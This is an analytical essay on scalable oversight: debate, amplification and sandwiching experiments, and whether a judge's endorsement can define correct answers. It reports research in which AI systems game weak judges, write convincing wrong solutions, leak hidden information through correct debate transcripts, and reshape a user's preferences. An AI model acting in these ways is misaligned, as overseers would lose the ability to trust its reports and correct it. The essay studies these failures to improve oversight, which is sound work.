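Moral realists such as Enoch deny that endorsement makes anything right. In a later book he defends "Robust Realism", which Manne and Sobel describe as the view that there are normative truths over and above all the natural facts, and that moral claims represent them. If he is right, the official is like someone reading a watch. Time, information and protection from manipulation matter because they make her more likely to get the answer right. The dilemma about C is then no longer a problem, because the council can describe a good judge in moral terms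 without using that description to define fairness.

Other philosophers take a position between this and pure procedure. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, points out that moral opinion has to survive appraisal by refined and complicated standards, not just feel comfortable. Someone who accepts only this can still criticise the official for reasoning badly, without claiming to know an independent truth about bus services.

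Realism removes the definitional circularity but not the epistemic circularity. In the comments under his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think a person's idealised attitudes always converge on the truth about value from realists who think they may not. He once thought the difference hardly mattered in practice, because reflecting as well as one can is the only method anyone has on either view. He has since become less sure that "reflecting as well as one can" describes a single method.

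The second sort of realism is more worrying for the council, because it allows that the official could have all the information, ample time and honest helpers and still reach a false verdict about fairness. A realist who doubts the verdict still has to find something independent to compare it with.

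## Mathematical models of debate and of judges who change

In a mathematical model of oversight, the modeler first stipulates the correct answer, then asks whether a judge with limited time and capable helpers will reach it. The judge can therefore be wrong, which was impossible under the plain endorsement definition. The force of the circularity objection depends on what the modeler stipulates.

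### Separating the target from the approximation

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, led a discussion of debate, amplification and similar schemes that started from a decision process everyone trusts, such as one person thinking about a question for as long as she likes. On this view, these schemes should speed up the process without changing its decisions. An AI trained with them might answer in seconds a question that would take the trusted process billions of years.

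Krueger concluded that it helps to separate an idealised process that defines what we want from the methods used to approximate it. Candidates for the ideal include a person with unlimited time and HCH, Christiano's endless tree of human copies. Debate and amplification are ways to approximate these ideals. The question of whether an approximation is faithful then has a right answer, even when the topic is fairness, so the circularity is no longer part of the definition of correctness.

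Krueger worried that nobody could find out that answer. Researchers can compare the AI's decisions with those of the trusted process on questions the process settles quickly, but not on questions that would take it billions of years. He wanted ideas for experiments that would do better than the naive plan, which is to train the AI on the quick questions and hope that it generalises to the slow ones.

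Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied that experiments alone could not be enough. If we treat the trusted process as a black box, there might be a class of questions that it can answer and the approximation can't. Passing any number of tests would show only that the tests didn't include such questions. Confidence would have to come from assumptions about how the trusted process works.

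His example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without running it. Suppose a woman's brain contains a hash function H and a secret value S, and that she can use both but can't inspect either. When she thinks of an input, her brain applies H to S and the input together. The first half of the result replaces S, and she becomes aware of the second half, which she can use as her next input. Now someone asks her what she would end up with after a million rounds, starting from a given word.

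With enough time, she can do it herself. Her helpers can't do it for her, because no amount of training on her reports would teach a model to imitate H. A tree of short-lived copies couldn't do it either, because each round needs the value of S from the previous round and no copy can tell the next one what her S is. Dai suggested that H might stand for philosophical deliberation, and S for any hidden information in the brain that deliberation uses and changes.

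Krueger answered that the human in these schemes is like a chief executive with AI advisers and can ignore all the advice, so given the same time, she should do at least as well as she would alone. He accepted that a scheme with less time has to divide the work, and that some problems may not divide well. Dai thought his own argument held even with unlimited time, and they did not resolve this.

Krueger's answer doesn't help much with the intended use, which is to get the result of very long deliberation in a short time. But nobody has shown that moral reflection is like a hash function. People can often explain a moral argument to each other, which would be impossible if moral reflection happened entirely in S. The example shows only that an ideal process can be well defined and still be out of reach for every assisted judge.

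Stuart Armstrong objected that the ideal and the approximation can't yet be fully separated, because manipulation is hard to define. Krueger was willing to set that difficulty aside for the discussion.

### What the debate theorems prove

Debate theory makes Krueger's separation exact by writing the ideal as a formula. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a general version. One debater proposes an answer y to a question x, and the two debaters then take turns to present arguments c₁, c₂ and so on. A judge v reads the transcript and decides whether it proves y. The correct answer is the y for which

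there is a c₁ such that, for every c₂, there is a c₃ such that … v accepts y.

The proposer has an opening argument and a good answer to every reply, so she can convince the judge whatever her opponent does. The human decides only at the end of each possible exchange. These decisions are the leaf judgements, the small ones that a human makes unaided at the bottom of a decomposed question.

Given this definition, a proposer has a winning strategy exactly when her answer is correct. If both debaters play perfectly, the verdict is the correct answer.

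Irving, Christiano and Amodei made debate attractive in 2018 by proving how much a weak judge can gain from it. Their judge can do only polynomial-time work, meaning that the time she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, she can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI gives her a proof to check, she can also confirm answers that would be very hard to find, such as a way of making a long list of logical conditions true together. If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of rounds, she can judge every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time.

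Lechner and colleagues doubt that this describes the real gap between people and AI. They think no AI is likely to solve the hardest cases of such problems, and that AI's advantage over people will more often come from facts it has learned about the world.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras improved the theory in 2024 by dropping the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Holland, Zhu and Xue restate the 2024 protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). The protocol applies to a long computation that follows written instructions and sometimes consults a human, who may give different answers to the same question. At each step of the computation, debater A reports the probability that the next bit is a 1. Debater B can challenge one report, and the judge then tests only that step by sampling the human's answers repeatedly.

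The protocol's two main assumptions are that the human's repeated answers are independent and that a small change in the probability of her answers changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. Under these assumptions, an honest A who defends a true claim wins with probability at least two thirds against any opponent. Both debaters need only polynomial time, and the number of samples depends on K, not on the length of the computation. The proof's constants are too large to be practical, requiring about 20 million samples of the disputed step for K = 1.

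Repeated sampling deals with noise in the human's answers. If she says yes 70% of the time, enough samples will measure that rate accurately, even if she is mistaken and should have said no. The theory does not represent what she should have said.

Brown-Cohen and other colleagues have since addressed further weaknesses. Their 2025 protocol deals with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw in a case so large that the honest debater can't find it. Under certain stability assumptions, the protocol lets an honest debater win with computing power comparable to the opponent's. A 2026 paper is about how little of a long computation the judge has to inspect.

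These results are about whether debate recovers the formula's answer from the human's judgements. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that such analyses treat those judgements as defining what is correct.

### An illustration: a table of leaf judgements

Suppose the official deciding about the night bus will call the taxi scheme fair if every objection has a reply she finds adequate. There are three possible objections and two possible replies. The table, which is only an illustration, shows whether she finds each reply adequate for each objection.

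| Objection | Reply: "Fares will match the bus fare" | Reply: "The taxi comes to your door" |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis could cost passengers more | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Passengers may wait longer | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Some cleaners have no smartphone to book with | Inadequate | Inadequate |

The table defines the scheme as unfair because neither reply meets the third objection. If the critic plays well, he raises that objection and wins, so the debate reaches that answer.

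Now suppose the critic doesn't think of the smartphones and complains about the cost instead. The defender replies that fares will match the bus fare, the official accepts this, and the debate ends with the verdict that the scheme is fair. According to the table, this verdict is wrong. Anyone with all six entries could show this without an opinion about buses, so the table can be used to check the debate's verdict.

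Next, suppose that the debaters play perfectly but the official makes a mistake in the table. She marks "The taxi comes to your door" as an adequate reply to the third objection because she assumes that the taxis will turn up without a booking. Every objection now has an adequate reply, so the scheme is fair according to the table, and a perfect debate leads to the same verdict. We would never find a discrepancy by comparing the debate with the table.

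In a longer debate, the critic could answer the reply by pointing out that the taxi comes only to people who have booked it, and the official might see her mistake. But she would then have to judge the longer exchange, and the theorem would take that judgement as given too.

She could discover this mistake by trying to get a taxi without a phone, because the mistake is about how the taxis work. Suppose instead that she fully understands the booking system and accepts the reply because she thinks door-to-door service for most passengers outweighs the loss to a few cleaners. If she is wrong, she is wrong about how much the cleaners' loss matters, and no test ride will reveal that.

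The formula therefore moves the circularity from the final verdict to the leaves. This is useful when the leaves are easier to judge than the original question, because people can argue about one small leaf instead of a whole transport policy. But it doesn't help if one of the leaves still contains all of the hard part of the question.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a reason to expect this. The paper is about safety research rather than values, and it focuses on judgements that have no clear criteria and that people get systematically wrong. One example is judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately built model is to whether the next AI system is scheming. Existing protocols assume that a single human can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly, but the paper predicts that some sub-questions will remain hard enough for experts to disagree about. Breaking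 a question into sub-questions still helps if each one is easier than the whole, but it is not known whether this is true of safety research.

The paper also warns that the errors may be correlated. Ten studies might each suggest that an AI is safe but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, which would make them much weaker evidence than ten independent studies. Leaf judgements about fairness can go wrong together in the same way. An official who tends to forget people without smartphones will forget them in every entry where they matter, so adding more entries won't average out the error.

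Safety researchers may disagree about whether the next AI system is scheming, but that question has a factual answer, whereas questions of fairness may not.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

The theorems describe debaters who already know what the judge will accept, but debaters in training have to discover it. Lechner and colleagues model this process as a series of rounds in which the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear the verdict. They never learn the correct answer, which is whatever the judge's rule implies under perfect play.

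One of their examples shows how a debater can win nearly all the time and still be wrong. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer has two possible arguments. One forces the correct verdict whatever the opponent says, while with the other the verdict depends on the opponent's reply. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the opponent gives replies that let her win. She then wins every round with the wrong answer and has no reason to change.

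This happens with probability 1/4, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, although the proposer expects to lose at most 1.5 debates in total. The opponent is playing badly, but the usual scoring doesn't penalise him because it is based only on his worst case, in which the proposer's arguments are unbeatable and the opponent loses every round. If the designers instead score him on the debates he could have won but didn't, he attacks the weak argument, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

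Judges can also give wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each guess, k corrupted labels add roughly k mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts can do much more harm in debate. If a learner would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number to the order of k times d. In another example, the debaters together make fewer than 9 mistakes on average with a reliable judge, but at least 150 if the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts.

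In this model, a verdict is "wrong" if it departs from the judge's own rule. Each rule implies exactly one set of correct answers, so a judge who makes the same mistake every time counts as following a different rule without error. If the official nearly always overlooks people without smartphones but remembers them in five debates, those five verdicts count as the wrong ones.

### Accepting an answer after enough checks

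Zhang, Foster and Sedoc avoid this by defining truth independently of the judge. They consider only statements that are either true or false. In their model, a person questions an AI about a claim and checks its responses, sometimes making mistakes.

The running example is a conference schedule that the AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and picks one at random to compare with the records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check will expose it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says, provided she compares the entries correctly.

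More generally, let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let c be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Evidence starts at 1. Each pass divides it by this number, and one failure ends the review with a rejection. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ.

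Suppose a check catches a false claim at least half the time when performed correctly, and she performs it correctly 95% of the time. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. After four passes, the evidence is about 13, and after five it is about 25, which exceeds the 20 she needs for δ = 5%. But every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by accident. Even if the AI answers every question adequately, the theorem guarantees only a 0.95⁵ chance, or about 77%, that she will accept a true claim.

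The method needs checks that are likely to catch errors. With a list of 20 requirements, the organiser would need 59 random checks to reach the same δ even if every check were flawless, so she would do better to read the whole list once.

The official's difficulty is establishing the value of q. To bound how often a check would pass an unfair scheme, someone has to know what makes a scheme unfair independently of the checks. The organiser gets her bound from the list and the records. The official could get one for claims such as "the taxis arrive within ten minutes" by sampling journeys. But if a fair scheme is just one that she endorses after checking, no false claim can pass, so q is zero by definition and the guarantee is worthless.

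Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the person. Answers that it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Since no people took part, the simulations do not measure how large c is for a human.

### Correct verdicts with side effects

Even when a verdict is correct and based on accurate reports, the debaters may have many honest ways to win. Holland and colleagues study what a debater could do with that choice. In their example, a debater who proves that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests somebody neglected its maintenance, a question nobody asked the judge to decide.

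A search problem shows how a correct answer can carry extra information. Three quarters of the marked entries in a long list are in one half of it, and the task is to return any marked entry. A program that looks in random places until it finds one always gives a correct answer, but three times out of four the answer comes from the half with more marks, so an observer learns something about where the marks are. The program could also favour one half slightly to send a signal, and every answer would still be correct.

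The debater can do something similar in the 2024 protocol by raising or lowering each reported probability by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact. If Δ is below a certain threshold, this changes her chance of winning by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the fact is fully revealed. With the proof's constants and K = 1, the threshold is 1/2,400, so revealing the fact fully can take several million steps. The result shows that the leak is possible, but it doesn't show that an ordinary debate would contain a large one.

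Holland and colleagues propose that B should also be able to challenge a persistent drift across many reports. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so a drift can be visible over a long window even when no single report looks wrong. In their model, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three fifths of the time, while a debater whose drift is large enough to show up over the window wins at most once in 150. The judge has to do more work, because she measures the drift against samples of human judgement. This challenge can't detect a debater who merely goes along with a bias in those judgements, because that debater doesn't drift from them.

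The side effects matter for later decisions. Two debates might both lead the official to the correct verdict on the night bus, one by describing the cleaners' walk home and the other by listing promises that the council has broken. After the second, she may trust the council less when she judges its next proposal. In the models so far, she follows a fixed rule, so they can't represent this change.

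### Models in which the AI changes the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge whom the AI can influence. At every step, the judge is in a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both the world and θ, and the judge may score the same action differently in different states. The AI's designers therefore have to decide which state's scores it should maximise.

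Their main example is Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If each exposure counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. If the original Bob's scores count throughout, the AI should never show him any conspiracy theories.

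The paper compares eight ways to decide.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| The person as she is at the end | Ignores what every earlier self thought of the change |
| The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her first views |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving on that path |
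| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One state that the designers consider the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every state she could reach, each of which must find the AI no worse than its absence | May allow only inaction |

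The second row is the endorsement definition if the person endorses the answer after the assistance process has finished. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is also close to common practice, because human raters usually judge an AI's response after reading it. Under this rule, the AI does best by converting Bob, even if it has only one step to act. The usual fix for the endorsement definition is to appeal to a judge under ideal conditions, which belongs in the seventh row.

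Judging every outcome by a person's initial preferences is not a safe alternative. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to dislike it.

More mathematics will not identify the right row. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look welcome. For example, a child might dread piano lessons and come to love them. The scores could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons and not of the conspiracy theories. The model doesn't include the reason for this difference, so whoever applies the model has to supply that reason.

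The model does have one reference point that doesn't depend on anybody's approval, which is how a person's states would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that the AI influences her if her states develop differently from that. Krueger suggested a similar comparison, imagining one copy of himself deciding with AI help and another without it. In principle, the comparison can show that the helper changed the official's mind about the taxis, but not whether the change was for the better, since informing her about the cleaners would also count as influence.

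### Scoring events from the final preference state

A more recent proposal gives the final state a limited role. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI will shape people's preferences whatever its designers intend, so the designers should govern this influence instead of trying to prevent it. They want an AI to improve a person's true well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these, which they call reflective endorsement, asks how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judging by the preferences she has at the end. If τ is the course of events and θ_T is her final preference state, the constraint is

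D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures her dissatisfaction and ε is the most that the designers will tolerate.

There are good reasons to listen to the later self, since people regret things they wanted at the time and are often glad afterwards of an effort that felt unpleasant. But the AI partly shapes θ_T. Of three possible outcomes for Bob, the constraint alone rules out only the one in which he recovers from believing conspiracy theories. It holds if the AI never shows him a conspiracy theory, because he is content at the end. It also holds if the AI shows him one at every step, because he ends as a contented conspiracy theorist. It fails if the AI shows him several and then stops, because he returns to his old self and regrets the episode.

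This is less dangerous than making the final evaluation the goal, because the constraint doesn't reward the AI for converting Bob, although it doesn't prevent the conversion either. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation, and that limit might rule out the conversion if someone can define manipulation without relying on Bob's later approval.

Their goal, a person's true well-being, avoids the definitional circularity because it includes objective aspects of a good life as well as satisfied preferences. Bob could therefore be badly off and not know it. But the AI can't observe his well-being directly, so it has to estimate it from his behaviour, his feedback and what he says. Once it has converted him, all three will suggest that he is doing well. To find out if he isn't, someone would need evidence that doesn't come from his own opinion of his new life, such as whether he still sleeps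 and works, or what has happened to his friendships.

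## Experiments in which the researchers know the answer and the judge does not

Researchers can test an assistance process by giving the judge a question whose answer they already know. They hide the answer from her, let the AI helpers assist her, and compare her verdict with the answer key. The helpers can't change the key, so a helper that misleads the judge lowers her score. This removes both kinds of circularity, because the key defines the correct answer and the researchers can use it to check her verdict without asking her again.

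The answer key can rely on human judgement. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, whose key comes from several people who answered without a time limit. The key is useful because what a passage says is a matter of fact, and people who take their time reading are more likely to get it right.

Answer keys can also contain mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates about programming problems. This led them to cases where the tests for marking a program didn't match the description of what the program should do. They could correct these mistakes because anyone can compare a test with a description.

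### Early results and why they differed

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022. Their participants could talk to a language model while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about QuALITY passages. People who had the model's help did better than both the model alone and people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which would score higher than either people or the model alone without anyone catching the model in an error. This advantage shrinks as models get better at the questions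 participants can already answer. But conversations may have been longer because the questions were harder, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

In the first experiments on QuALITY, debates of only one or two turns didn't help judges. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with skilled human debaters who could read the passage when the judge could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AIs. Human judges then reached 88% and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. But when Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic the same year, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. When the judge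 could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The hidden passage explains part of the difference. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge information she could not otherwise get. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from giving her evidence rather than from helping her check arguments.

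Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because judges who hear both sides should do better than judges who hear only one side, which is wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. They tested whether debate could help a weak AI judge label a stronger AI's answers as right or wrong, so that developers could train on the labels. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. In the debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

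The team tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all of which a computer could mark. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the pairs, although for one of them the gain fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs. Where it helped, it did so mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing.

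Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Without a critic, one of the judges that didn't benefit worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

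The team recommends testing for both conditions before using debate to produce labels. But the tester has to know which solutions are wrong to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising them. A council using debate to decide whether its taxi scheme was fair couldn't run that part of the test.

Debaters who are trying to win may not be the most useful helpers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for each side. Less expert AI judges identified the truth 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The judge endorses its verdict under both methods, so counting endorsements would not have shown which was better.

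### Judges who start with an opinion

People often have an opinion before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each participant recorded an answer, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, then answered again. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

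Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about. They recruited 507 people across five conditions, and about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so an earlier session could not affect their judgment.

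| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 experiment, the difference was largest for people with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after a consultancy. Sceptics were right 4.7 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

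The gain in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because there were two possible answers and the debate group began below 50%. Its accuracy would have risen to 50% on average if its members had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. Taking a majority vote among several people who had each read the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%.

These figures also show that a judge can be badly wrong about whether a session helped her. In 140 of the COVID-19 consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did. If Rahman and colleagues had asked these judges whether the consultant helped,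 many might have said yes.

Confidence was more informative in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Across their debate and deliberation conditions, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those that judges gave with at least 85% confidence. An overseer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust, but she would need an answer key for similar questions to know that confident verdicts were more likely to be correct.

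AI judges gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had earlier found that AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, beating the human judges. A method that works with human judges may therefore fail when developers replace them with AI to save money, and may work with one AI judge but not another.

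### When the judge mostly trusts the AI

In most consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time. A real overseer is more likely to face an AI that is usually right, which tempts the overseer to stop checking. Recchia and colleagues therefore told their participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could question a model that had got three of the four right. Afterwards, they were correct 71% of the time, while copying the model's original answers would have given them 75%. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the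 questions the model had got wrong.

The second study gave people much better conditions. The team paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Ten other people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers.

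The research tended to make people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims, whether or not the claim mattered to the conclusion. This is a reason for caution about defining the correct answer as the one a person would endorse after more time and research, because these participants had both and still tended to become more certain of GPT-4's errors.

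### Scoring the advantage of truth over deception

Participants in the second study could have scored 75% by believing everything GPT-4 told them. A judge's high score may therefore reflect the AI's honesty more than the oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would get excellent accuracy with today's mostly truthful models, even though it involves no oversight.

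They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it. Let p_F be the probability she gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the AI completely in both cases, so the AI gains nothing from honesty.

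The team tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version of the score equal to 2(p_T − p_F), which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. The judge scored 1.24 without any help and 1.23 after reading one argument for one side. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. It differed from reading a single argument only in that the judge could question the consultant, and the team suggests that this made the judge easier to manipulate.

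Debate's lead over giving the judge no help is small for an experiment with 100 questions and one judge. Relying on the score also means assuming that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like a deceptive model. Researchers can't calculate the score without an answer key, because they have to know which answer is false before they can tell an AI to defend it.

### Approval that rises without correctness

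The experiments so far mostly test helpers not trained to please the judge. Training on her approval rewards a model for finding her blind spots. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train models on people's ratings.

One of their models answered questions about QuALITY passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. Both were trained with an automatic stand-in for human approval. The first model's reward came from a separate model trained on human ratings, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot answers. The second model's reward depended on whether its code passed the two simplest tests, because the team had noticed that people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes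 to judge each answer about the passages, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

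The share of outputs that were actually correct hardly changed. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

Carelessness doesn't explain why judges approved more wrong programs, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Without the answer key, the higher approval would have looked like progress. Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few examples themselves may miss the problem, because the same outputs can mislead them too.

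These numbers are in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examine the code and experiments and conclude that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback gives a model incentives to mislead people. But the table comes from a flawed training setup, so we shouldn't use it to estimate how often ordinary training has this effect.

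An experiment with an AI judge provides better evidence for the general pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. They had the correct answers but kept them out of this training. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

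In a second version, the team also trained the model to act as a critic, arguing that a given solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the criticism before deciding. Accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer than without a critic, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

The judge's scores rose less in the version with a critic. A developer who saw only those scores might therefore have chosen the version without one, which was getting worse at mathematics. The developer also could not have used the scores to decide to stop training at the early peak, because the scores kept rising after it.

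The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. To find a restriction that worked, they used the answer key to check how each version affected the judge's accuracy.

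### Planting errors on purpose

A researcher can create a reference point by putting a mistake into a piece of work and seeing whether anyone finds it, even if she doesn't know whether the rest of the work is correct.

Researchers at OpenAI have tested AI critics on work with known flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, then tested whether AI-written critiques helped others find the flaws. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into AI-written code and record them, so the team could check whether a critic reported those bugs. They also tested critics on code with naturally occurring errors, where people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This preference is closer to an endorsement than a check against a known answer, because it depends on what the raters thought of the critiques.

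Planting errors lets researchers measure how many faults a critic misses, but not how many it reports that don't exist. If the critic reports something other than the planted bug, that report may be false or may describe a real bug that nobody knew about. Elasky and colleagues note that critics do report nonexistent problems, so someone has to check each extra report.

In principle, researchers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose an editor plants 10 false figures in a report, and reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 false figures that were already there. If reviewers find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the report originally had about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real errors, and about three remain.

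This estimate fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, and they may well be. For their benchmark, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues asked an AI to invent plausible wrong solutions to the mathematics problems and to remove anything in the style or wording that would let a judge spot the false solution without following the mathematics. Even carefully planted errors, though, are limited to those somebody thought of, and real errors may include others.

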